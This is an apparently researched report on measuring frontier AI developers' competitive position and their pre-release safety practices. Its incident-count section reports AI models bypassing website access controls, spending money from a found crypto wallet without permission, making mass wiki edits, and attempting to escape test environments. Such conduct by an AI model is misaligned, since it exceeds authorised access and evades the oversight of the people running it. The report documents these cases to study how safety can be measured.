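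In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a laggard gambles when it still has a realistic chance of winning, and inputs can also help show whether it does. If two developers are both six months behind, the one with three times as many chips probably has the better chance. Unlike lag, inputs don't make a developer look further behind when it spends longer testing a finished model.

### The compute behind one model

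The narrowest measure of compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a single model's training run. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates for four models, with their ECI scores as of May 2026.

| Model | Developer and release date | Training compute (operations) | Epoch AI's confidence label | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> | Speculative | 147.4 |
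| GPT-5 | OpenAI, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely | 148.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | Alibaba, July 2025 | 4.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | Likely | 145.8 |

Training compute would overstate xAI's position in mid-2025. Grok 4 took about 7.6 times as much compute as GPT-5 and 86 times as much as Kimi K2.5, but it scored slightly lower than both. Kimi K2.5 came out six months later, so Moonshot could use newer methods. But Alibaba released its model in the same month as Grok 4 and came within 2 points of it with about 1% of the compute.

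The compute estimates are uncertain, but only very large errors would change this conclusion. If Grok 4's true figure were a tenth of the estimate, it would still be almost nine times Kimi K2.5's. Missing data is a bigger problem. The same table has no training compute estimates for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the best models at the time.

Training compute is even less useful for comparing models from different years, because developers learn to train better models with less compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) took less than a quarter of the compute of the original GPT-4 (March 2023) and scored almost 15 points higher.

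### How much compute does each developer have?

A broader measure is the combined computing power of all the chips a developer can use for research, training and serving customers. Epoch AI expresses this in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated speed. The medians and intervals below are for December 2025 and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The last column divides each median by 16 million, the approximate number of H100-equivalents running worldwide according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

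| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 7% |
| Meta | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 6% |
| xAI (now part of SpaceX) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 4% |

These totals far exceed what any one training run uses. At 30% of its rated speed, OpenAI's whole fleet could in theory have repeated GPT-5's estimated training run in about 18 hours. Developers use most of their chips for other things. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving customers and research, and that in 2024 it used more of its research compute for experiments than for final training runs.

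A large total can therefore exaggerate how much compute a developer has for its next model. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training in 2025, so its gap with OpenAI in research compute was probably smaller than the gap in the table. Younger companies often have few customers and can devote most of their chips to research, though they may struggle to get enough chips (Fortune, 2026).

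### Where the estimates come from

OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable because the company has disclosed the electrical power of the data centers it uses, which reached 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into a number of chips, using the mix that Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. As a check, it also makes an estimate from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing, which gives a similar result of 1.64 million H100-equivalents.

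The main evidence on Anthropic's computing capacity is a leaked memo OpenAI wrote for its investors, which put it at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had a reason to make its rival look small, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error in this figure. The memo's figure is 74% of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips and rapid growth late in the year could each explain part of the difference. The memo also suggests that compute is one of the measures OpenAI's managers watch.

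The estimate for Google DeepMind needs the most guesswork, because Google doesn't publish how much of its compute DeepMind gets. Epoch AI calculated it in three steps:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents, of which about 69% were up and running, or 3.42 million.
2. Half of these served Google's cloud business, and DeepMind's models used perhaps 35% of that half. DeepMind used perhaps 57% of the other half.
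3. DeepMind's overall share was therefore 0.5 × 35% + 0.5 × 57% = 46%, or about 1.58 million.

The two percentages in the second step could easily be wrong, and DeepMind's overall share could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Meta's figure has the same weakness, because Meta also uses its chips to choose the posts and ads people see on its social networks.

We therefore can't tell from the table whether OpenAI or DeepMind had more compute. If the two estimates are independent and each roughly follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that OpenAI was ahead is only about 60%. The comparison also depends on what counts as a developer's compute. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, and including the chips it uses for this could raise OpenAI's total by up to about 25%.

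### Share of the world's compute

A developer's share of world compute adds little to a comparison of developers on any one date, because dividing all their compute by the same total doesn't change their order. The share is more useful for tracking change over time. The world's compute roughly tripled in 2025, so a developer whose compute only doubled would have lost about a third of its share. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold, so its share rose.

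The world total is uncertain too, because chips take time to install. If the delay between sale and use is two quarters instead of one, the total falls from 16 million to about 12 million, and OpenAI's share rises from 11% to 15%.

Chip ownership can be a very misleading measure of a developer's position in the race. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), while OpenAI and Anthropic rented almost all of theirs. A ranking by ownership would put Google far ahead of both, although Google DeepMind may have used less compute than OpenAI. Epoch AI also found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the total, up from 63% in early 2024. Developers that rent from these companies could have used much of the added compute.

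Compute data also leaves out many of the laggards. Epoch AI's estimates of use cover only the five American developers in the table. All Chinese companies together owned an estimated total of just over 5% of the world's AI compute, or about 1 million H100-equivalents, which is less than Anthropic alone was using. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad. It also doesn't show how much Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai had, so researchers can't use it to compare them.

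### Does compute predict the next leader?

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was third in estimated compute, but by early November 2026 it was first on the ECI. Growth in compute matched the later ranking better than the amount of compute did. During 2025, estimated compute grew 5.7-fold at Anthropic, 4.5-fold at OpenAI and 3.8-fold at DeepMind, and their best ECI scores in early November 2026 were in the same order.

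A matching order among three developers is weak evidence, because it would occur by chance one time in six. A researcher who tried both the amount of compute and its growth would have a one in three chance of finding at least one match. The growth rates are also uncertain, since DeepMind's compute at the end of 2024 could have been between 214,000 and 775,000 H100-equivalents.

The estimates also came late, as Epoch AI didn't publish its December 2025 figures until September 2026. At 14 ECI points a year, the frontier would have moved by about 10 points in the meantime, more than the gap between Anthropic and Google in November. Researchers can use the figures to study past decisions, but regulators couldn't have used them to spot a developer falling behind in spring 2026.

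### Rented chips and cloud deals

Announcements of cloud deals are more timely. In April 2026, Anthropic signed large expansions with Amazon and Google, including a target of 1 gigawatt of Amazon's Trainium chips by the end of 2026. But deals can be signed before the chips are running. Meta agreed to several large cloud deals in late 2025, and Epoch AI thinks little or none of that capacity was running by the end of 2025.

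One deal can also change two developers' positions at once. By May 2026, Anthropic had agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Renting Colossus 1 alone would raise Anthropic's compute by about a quarter from its December figure and cut xAI's by about half.

A laggard that rents its chips to a leader might have given up on winning, which the theory predicts would give it less reason to take safety risks. Or it might be raising money for another attempt. xAI planned to expand Colossus 2 to about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, more than twice its total at the end of 2025, so its rental deal alone doesn't show that it had dropped out of the race.

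Renting also ties compute closely to money. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its compute spending was expected to double in the next quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. A good model brings in customers and investors, whose money pays for the chips that train the next one. Compute therefore partly reflects past success and partly reflects funding, which may affect safety in its own right.

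### What do talent flows measure?

Analysts mainly measure talent in two ways. *Net flow* is the number of people who join a company minus the number who leave, and analysts often report it as a ratio of arrivals to departures. *Retention* is the share of new staff who are still there after a set time.

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) published early figures from public LinkedIn profiles. Engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Between DeepMind and Anthropic, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. Anthropic still had 80% of its staff two years after they joined, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

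The two measures give different impressions of DeepMind. It kept its staff almost as well as Anthropic did, but its engineers were far more likely to move to Anthropic than Anthropic's were to move to DeepMind. Both can be true if few people left DeepMind but many of those who did went to Anthropic. SignalFire says some of the imbalance was to be expected, since DeepMind had a larger and longer-serving team for a new company to recruit from.

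SignalFire left xAI and DeepSeek out of its retention figures because they were too new, and it couldn't separate Meta's AI staff from the rest of the company. SignalFire (2026) has no newer figures for retention at each developer or for moves between them.

More recent data comes from Zeki, a British company that tracks 20,900 researchers and engineers at 10 companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that DeepMind's ratio of arrivals to departures fell from about 12 to 1 in spring 2023 to about 2 to 1 in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1 at Anthropic. Of the people who had left DeepMind in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

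These ratios depend heavily on how fast a company is growing. If a company's staff grows by a fraction *g* in a year and a fraction *d* of the original staff leave, it must hire enough people to cover both. Its ratio is then

arrivals/departures = (*g* + *d*)/*d* = 1 + *g*/*d*.

Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 27% a year at DeepMind, 97% at OpenAI and 152% at Anthropic. If 10% of staff left each company every year, the ratios of hires to departures would be 3.7, 10.7 and 16.2. Anthropic would look over four times as successful as DeepMind, even though both kept their staff equally well. Hiring costs money, so this is another way funding affects the measure.

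Counting people also ignores their skills. According to Nolan, 19.2% of those who left DeepMind in the previous year specialized in large language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of those who joined. With two arrivals for every departure, DeepMind would have gained about 31 of these specialists for every 19 it lost, so what Zeki calls a net loss is a loss only as a share of staff. The people it lost may still have been harder to replace. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-led Gemini, left for OpenAI, and the Nobel Prize winner John Jumper left for Anthropic, but a headcount includes each of them as just one departure.

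### Ranking employers by the moves between them

A more sophisticated method accounts for where people come from. *Ranking Firms Using Revealed Preference* (Sorkin, 2017) ranked American employers by treating each worker's move between two companies as a choice between them. A company ranks highly if it hires people away from other highly ranked companies and loses few of its own. Google's original method for ranking web pages similarly ranked a page highly if other highly ranked pages linked to it.

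Let *M*<sub>kj</sub> be the number of people who move to company *k* from company *j*. The value of company *k* is

*v*<sub>k</sub> = (Σ<sub>j</sub> *M*<sub>kj</sub> *v*<sub>j</sub>) / (number who leave *k*).

Each arrival counts for more if it comes from a company with a high value. Since every company's value depends on the others', the equations have to be solved together.

Take three invented developers, A, B and C, with these moves in one year:

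| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 | 0 |
| B | 30 | – | 20 |
| C | 0 | 80 | – |

Only the relative values matter, so we can set C's value to 1. C lost 80 people and gained 20 from B, so 1 = 20*v*<sub>B</sub>/80, which makes B's value 4. A lost 20 people and gained 30 from B, so A's value is 30 × 4/20 = 6. These values also satisfy B's equation, since (20 × 6 + 80 × 1)/50 = 4.

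B would rank first by the ratio of arrivals to departures, with 2.0 to A's 1.5. Sorkin's method ranks A first because more people moved from B to A than from A to B, while B gets most of its new staff from C. It also ranks A above C, although nobody moved between them. Arena's formula similarly ranks models that have never been compared directly. The two formulas have the same form, which here gives a 6/(6 + 4), or 60%, chance that someone chooses A over B.

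These values still need correcting because a large company has more people who could leave, and a company that makes many offers will attract more people even if it isn't especially desirable. Sorkin therefore multiplies each value by the company's share of all staff and divides by its share of all job offers. He also adjusts for layoffs, but this example omits that step.

| Developer | Value before correction | Share of staff | Share of offers | Corrected value |
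|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 20% | 50% | 2.4 |
| B | 4 | 50% | 30% | 6.7 |
| C | 1 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

B is now well ahead. A had gained staff from B mainly because A was small and made a lot of offers. The same could be true of a fast-growing developer such as Anthropic, so SignalFire's ratios alone can't show that engineers preferred Anthropic.

The method would be difficult to apply to AI developers. Sorkin had data on about half a million employers, and used where people without jobs found work to estimate each employer's share of job offers. AI developers probably hire few researchers who are out of work, so a study would need a substitute, such as where new PhD graduates go. The method also can't rank a developer unless people move both to and from it. It assumes that workers broadly agree on which employers are better, apart from individual luck and taste. If some researchers care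 most about safety and others about pay, a single ranking would hide the difference.

Even a perfect ranking based on talent flows would show where people want to work, not whose models are best. In Sorkin's data, 37% of direct moves between employers came with lower earnings, which suggests that people often valued something other than pay.

### Why do AI researchers move?

Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan several reasons for the recent departures. Rivals made large cash offers, and OpenAI and Anthropic could offer shares before going public. Morale was low, and some researchers disliked the shift from open-ended science to products. Staff were also frustrated about Google's place in the AI race, so being behind may have caused some of the departures. Using departures to predict a developer's position might therefore only measure the position the developer already had.

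Access to chips can also attract staff. When Meta was recruiting in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Compute and talent flows are therefore not independent measures. If a developer is falling behind on both, the second measure may add little evidence to the first.

Pay doesn't explain every decision to stay or leave. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match Meta's offers in 2025 and said that employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop. Some may have stayed for the company's mission, but they may also have expected their shares to rise.

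Some people move over safety concerns, as Anthropic's founders did when they left OpenAI. Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised the company's priorities, and joined Anthropic later that month.

Measuring position by talent flows creates a serious problem for testing the claim, because taking safety risks can itself drive researchers away. Suppose a developer at the frontier cuts its safety testing, and 20 researchers leave for a more careful rival in protest. The developer's talent flow gets worse, so it seems to be falling behind. Someone using this measure would then conclude that a lagging developer took more risk, even though it took the risk before the researchers left and its models were as good as ever.

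Talent flows can therefore make race position appear to affect safety risk-taking when it doesn't, while release dates tend to hide a real effect. Combining the two measures wouldn't solve the problem, because nobody knows how large either bias is.

A researcher could reduce the bias by leaving out safety staff, or by counting only people whose work has little to do with safety, such as engineers who make chips run faster. But those people may still care about safety, and there would be fewer moves to count. Interviews with people who have changed jobs would help show how often safety is the reason.

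For now, the ECI gap or lag is the best measure of position. Growth in total compute is best used separately, as a sign of whether a laggard could catch up. Talent flows are too closely tied to safety to be a main measure.

| Measure | What it captures | Delay | Noise | Link to funding or safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rank | Standing in a public popularity contest | Days to weeks after release | High: a few points can move a model several places | Funding: rich developers can test more versions |
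| Arena rating | How often users prefer a model's answers | Days to weeks after release | Moderate: reflects style as well as ability | Same as for rank |
| ECI gap | Difference in general capability | Often days after release, with later revisions | Moderate: several points near the frontier | Safety: leaves out models that developers hold back |
| METR time horizon | Length of tasks a model can complete | Varies, and METR skips some models | High when comparing models of similar age | Safety: depends partly on access for evaluators |
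| Lag from release dates | Months since the frontier passed a developer's best model | Rises daily until the next release | High: tiny score differences can change it by months | Safety: longer testing makes a developer look behind |
| Compute of one training run | Size of one investment in a model | Often no figure for leading closed models | Very high | Funding: strong |
| Total compute in use | Capacity for research, training and customers | About nine months for the latest estimates | High, especially for Google and Meta | Funding: very strong. Safety: weak |
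| Share of world compute | Growth compared with the rest of the world | Same as for total compute | Higher, because the world total is also uncertain | Same as for total compute |
| Arrivals-to-departures ratio | Hiring, growth and ability to keep staff | Weeks to months | High: depends on public profiles and growth | Funding: strong. Safety: people may leave in protest |
| Two-year retention | Ability to keep staff | At least two years | Moderate, but unavailable for newer developers | Funding and safety: both affect who stays |
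| Sorkin's ranking | Which employers workers prefer | Probably years, to observe enough moves | High with so few developers | Safety: strong if workers value it |

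## How can a developer's safety risk-taking be measured?

The best evidence of a developer's safety risk-taking is what it did before releasing a model, compared with how dangerous the model was. Public records of this are patchy. Outsiders can sometimes find out how long independent testers had with a model, but they rarely know when training finished, and several developers publish almost nothing about their tests. The AI Safety Index collects much of the available evidence, but most of it isn't about testing before release.

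### Four meanings of safety

People use the word "safety" for what a developer promises, what it does before release, how the released model behaves, and how much harm follows. Suppose a developer promises outside testers four weeks with each new model but gives them only one week with the latest. The model refuses nearly all dangerous requests, and nobody comes to harm in its first year. The developer took a risk by cutting the testing, even though the promise, the model's behaviour and the outcome all look good.

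The claim that lagging developers take more safety risk is about what they do before release, because that is when they can save time. Their promises are weak evidence of what they do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what developers typically promise, such as when they will run tests and when they would halt a release. Four leading developers have weakened their promises to pause, but that alone doesn't show that they test less. A model's behaviour and the harm it causes are also imperfect measures of risk-taking, because behaviour depends partly on the developer's technical skill, and harm depends partly on luck and on who uses the model.

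A model can also do damage before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that public release is no longer the most important barrier to harm. A good measure would therefore cover how carefully developers use new models internally. But outsiders have little oversight of that use, and developers have little guidance on what to disclose about it, according to Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

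### What does the AI Safety Index measure?

The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Main subject |
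|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests of current models for dangerous abilities |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, safeguards, incidents and military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published rules for managing severe risks |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans, research and internal controls for extreme risks |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
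| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation |

Seven experts graded the companies, each only in domains close to their own expertise. They gave each company one letter grade per domain and decided for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them within each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

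Risk Assessment is the only domain that mainly covers what developers do before release, so pre-release practice makes up about a sixth of the overall score. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ in this domain, although their overall scores differ. A researcher testing whether lagging developers take more safety risk should therefore use the Risk Assessment grade instead of the overall one.

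Even that grade partly measures openness. The institute relies mainly on public information, cannot verify companies' statements, and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It sent the companies a survey to fill some gaps, but only Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai returned it. Z.ai answered that it had commissioned no outside testing before releasing GLM-5. The institute found no public mention of outside testing by DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. All four companies received an F for Risk Assessment, although the three that didn't return the survey may have done some testing. Returning the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, so a company that doesn't return it can lose credit both for that and for practices it hasn't disclosed.

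The institute assesses one main model per company, so its grades are sensitive to timing. Anthropic had run *uplift trials* on Claude Opus 4.6 but ran none on Opus 4.7, the model assessed in the summer edition. These trials compare how well people do a dangerous task with and without AI help.

Grades are also difficult to compare across editions. The summer edition added indicators for safety incidents and military use, and Robert Trager joined the review panel. xAI's grade fell, but this was also the first time it had not returned the survey. Researchers can't recalculate the grades without the new indicators, because each reviewer gave a single grade for a whole domain and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

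The reviewers also knew which company they were grading. One of them, Trager, co-wrote two of the models described earlier in which laggards tend to take more risk. That isn't evidence of bias, but a stricter test would hide the companies' names, although experts might still recognise some of the AI models.

Finally, the institute chose the companies partly by their Arena rankings in April 2026, so most developers far from the frontier are missing. This makes it harder to look for a hump shape in risk-taking.

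### How long did the developer test?

The time between the end of training and release would show how long a developer had to test the finished model, but the date training ended is rarely public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that seven developers disclosed the stages of a model's release, such as internal use and testing by trusted partners, but a list of stages doesn't show how long each one lasted.

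One proxy for safety risk-taking is the time between outside testers' first access to a model and its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used an AI model to collect both dates from public documents and checked some by hand.

| Model | First dated outside access | Release | Days between | Time one tester had |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 | METR: three weeks |
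| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 | AISI: under a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 | AISI: 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 | AISI: 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 | SecureBio: 8 days |

These gaps don't measure the time since training ended, because testers often receive an early version that the developer is still changing. They also don't reflect caution at earlier stages. For example, Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 until it had better safeguards, but a pause during training doesn't lengthen the time between training and release.

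A long delay isn't always the developer's choice, either. In June 2026, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger a release to allow time for safety evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. It would be a mistake to count that delay as a sign of OpenAI's own caution.

A model may also have several release dates. Moonshot let people use Kimi K3 online from 16 July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) recommends recording when a developer announced a model, offered it online and published its weights, and when different kinds of user could actually run it. The date the weights were published is especially important for safety, because the developer can't withdraw them.

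The time outside testers get is easier to interpret, and it can be compared with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. METR first received a version of GPT-5 20 business days before the model's release, though METR's evaluation took only three weeks. None of the other testers in the table had that long.

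But one tester's time with a model may not be typical. SecureBio, which tests for biological risks, spent 8 days on GPT-5.5, while OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest continuous access for any tester was between two and three weeks. The quality of access also matters. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with strict usage limits. Apollo Research decided not to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long.

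miclchen's list covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which is the main problem for testing whether lagging developers take more safety risk. The institute's survey adds little about lagging developers except that Z.ai commissioned no outside tests. Testers also depend on developers' goodwill for access, which may discourage them from complaining publicly about short deadlines.

### Which tests did it run, and when did it publish them?

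Another possible measure is the number of days between a model's release and its safety report. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments by the time they release a model, so for companies under these laws, a delay of zero mostly shows compliance.

A report can also be on time but incomplete. Google's report on Gemini 3.1 Pro referred readers to an earlier report on Gemini 3 Pro for more details of its evaluations. The institute found no dangerous-capability evaluations for DeepSeek V4 or Mistral Large 3 by its June cut-off. A researcher should record these delays as ongoing, because leaving the two models out would remove some of the least open developers from the data.

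Release and report dates are usually public, so a researcher could collect them, but the Index has no indicator for the delay.

The share of promised evaluations that a developer carries out measures corner-cutting more directly. Anthropic describes its general process as combining red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), uplift trials, long multi-step tasks, and automated tests of knowledge and skill. For Opus 4.7, it did three of these four, or 75%, and left out the uplift trials. That may have been reasonable, since Anthropic had already judged the model less capable than Claude Mythos Preview.

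This measure favours developers that promise little. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral have published no safety framework of their own, so there is little to check them against. A developer could also improve its share by deleting promises.

Checking every developer against the same list would solve that problem. The institute's grading sheets cover five dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming by the model, and manipulation of people. Anthropic and Google reported evaluations for all five, and OpenAI, Meta and xAI reported them for four. The other four companies reported no risk assessment for any of the five dangers.

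A simple count still doesn't measure quality. It gives xAI and OpenAI the same score, although one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's assessment and two reviewers considered OpenAI's coverage the broadest. A better measure would score the depth of each evaluation, including whether outsiders repeated it and whether a bad result could stop the release.

### How well does the model resist misuse?

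Tests of a finished model can reveal weak safeguards that a developer's own report leaves out. The Index uses several public safety benchmarks for this. Some developers also pay outsiders to find *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first jailbreak that could make GPT-5.5 answer all five test questions on biological risks. Participants had to keep their findings secret, so other researchers can't use the results to compare developers.

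Testing the same model with and without safeguards is one way to separate their effect on risk from that of the model's capability. Meta did this for Muse Spark. The model met Meta's threshold for high risk in chemistry and biology without safeguards, and Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower once they were applied.

But these are Meta's own ratings, and an independent tester would need access to both versions. OpenAI and Meta say they give some testers a version without the usual safety training, but most of the lagging developers don't disclose any such arrangement. For an open-weight model, testers should also try to remove the safeguards, since anyone who downloads it can do the same.

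### Why do incident counts mislead?

Accident counts depend heavily on how much people use a model and how honestly its developer reports problems, so they may not be more objective than test grades. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its models by 16 October 2026. In one, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet online and spent money from it without permission.

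A developer that had published nothing would have a count of zero, but that wouldn't make it safer than OpenAI. The number of published cases is roughly

runs × rate of misbehaviour × share detected × share published,

where a run is one attempt by a model at a task. Take two invented developers:

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Rate of misbehaviour | 0.1% | 1% |
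| Actual cases | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share detected | 80% | 20% |
| Share of detected cases published | 50% | 5% |
| Published cases | 400 | 10 |

Developer A publishes 40 times as many cases as B, although its models misbehave a tenth as often.

A developer that runs more tests designed to provoke misbehaviour will find more incidents, even though the extra testing is a sign of caution. Mills reports that companies do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in September 2026. Some of these runs are meant to provoke misbehaviour. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape from a secure test environment in 1.5% of runs, on tasks that Anthropic had designed to be impossible to complete without escaping.

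Detection also changes over time. In October, OpenAI added four June cases to its list, and it had learned of three of them only in August or September. It has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all evaluations. Better monitoring should uncover more cases, so OpenAI's count could rise as its practices improve.

Developers may differ even more in how much they publish. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 incidents, 24 of them from public documents. Of those 24, 21 come from Anthropic's safety reports and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

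Developers can decide that an incident isn't worth publishing. OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German coding wiki, but OpenAI didn't disclose this at first because it was similar to incidents it had already shared, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Outside researchers made the edits public. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far wouldn't cover such events. The EU's code sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the wiki incident doesn't fit neatly into either category.

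Independent databases avoid some of this dependence on developers but have other problems. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that classifies incidents from news articles. Famous companies may appear in it more often because they attract more coverage. What counts as one incident also varies. The OECD's entry *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) covers breaches at several companies, and the wiki incident could count as one case or 15,000.

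*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) identifies seven ways reporting systems differ, including who must report, whether anyone enforces the rules, and whether near misses count. Researchers could compare developers' incident counts more fairly if all developers reported under the same rules and published their number of runs.

For now, the details of individual cases are more useful than the total. The unauthorized cryptocurrency payment took place on 26 June, but OpenAI didn't discover it until September, so its monitoring missed it for more than two months. OpenAI also said it had since blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which implies that some models had access before. Both details are relevant to the claim because they describe OpenAI's precautions. But to compare OpenAI with other developers,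 a researcher would need similar details from them.

### Comparing precautions with danger

Two developers who test their models equally can take different amounts of risk if one model is more dangerous. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models a developer that can give a new AI system to defenders before attackers can use it. Early access was usually the developer's best choice at each step between five successive AI models. The case for it was strongest at the largest jump in hacking ability, from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where it was the best choice in 95% of simulations.

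The benefit depended on the capability gap between defenders and attackers, not on how capable the newest system was. A laggard's release may therefore need less caution if attackers can already use an equally capable system. It still needs some caution if the earlier systems had strong safeguards and the laggard's has weak ones.

Safety risk-taking can then be defined as the share of necessary precautions that a developer leaves out:

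shortfall = 1 − (precautions taken ÷ precautions needed).

The shortfall is zero if the developer does at least as much as the danger requires. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets a similar aim, that the most severe risks should receive attention "commensurate with their magnitude". Because this definition of the shortfall takes danger into account, it can help distinguish the position version of the claim from the exposure version.

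Suppose a leader gives outside testers 30 days with its model, a laggard gives them 5, and the leader's model is three times as dangerous. The table shows how far each developer falls short of three invented standards for how much testing is enough.

| Standard | Days the leader needs | Leader's shortfall | Days the laggard needs | Laggard's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every model | 20 | 0% | 20 | 75% |
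| Proportional to danger | 30 | 0% | 10 | 50% |
| Rises steeply with danger | 60 | 50% | 6 | 17% |

The laggard takes more risk under the first two standards, but the leader does under the third. Comparing the number of days alone can't settle which standard is right. Experts would need to agree on one before seeing the data, and researchers should check whether their results change under other reasonable standards.

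The definition also needs an estimate of danger that doesn't come from the developer's own tests. Otherwise, a developer could appear to need few precautions because it never looked for dangerous abilities. Independent tests, such as AISI's hacking tasks, could provide this estimate.

Researchers should use the ECI to measure position and separate tests of dangerous abilities to measure danger, although the two measures will still overlap. If they used the ECI for both, a score that was too low would make a laggard look further behind and its model less dangerous. The laggard's testing would then look more adequate than it was, which could hide a real effect of position.

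Some comparisons don't depend on the exact standard. If a developer tests a new model less than its last one, and the new model is at least as dangerous, the developer is taking at least as much risk under any standard that requires no less testing for more dangerous models. AISI had 8 days with Opus 4.5, six of them working days, and three working days with Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.6 was at least as dangerous, this part of Anthropic's testing became less adequate. But US government testers had about a week with each model, so Anthropic's testing as a whole may have changed less.

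## Do the developers that are behind have worse safety records?

Developers that are behind mostly do have worse safety records. In the summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index, the three developers with the most capable models had the three best scores, and the one furthest behind had the worst. But the scores partly measure how much a company discloses, and they separate developers into two groups more clearly than they track how far behind each one is. Earlier editions also give little evidence that developers become less careful after falling behind.

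### Nine developers side by side

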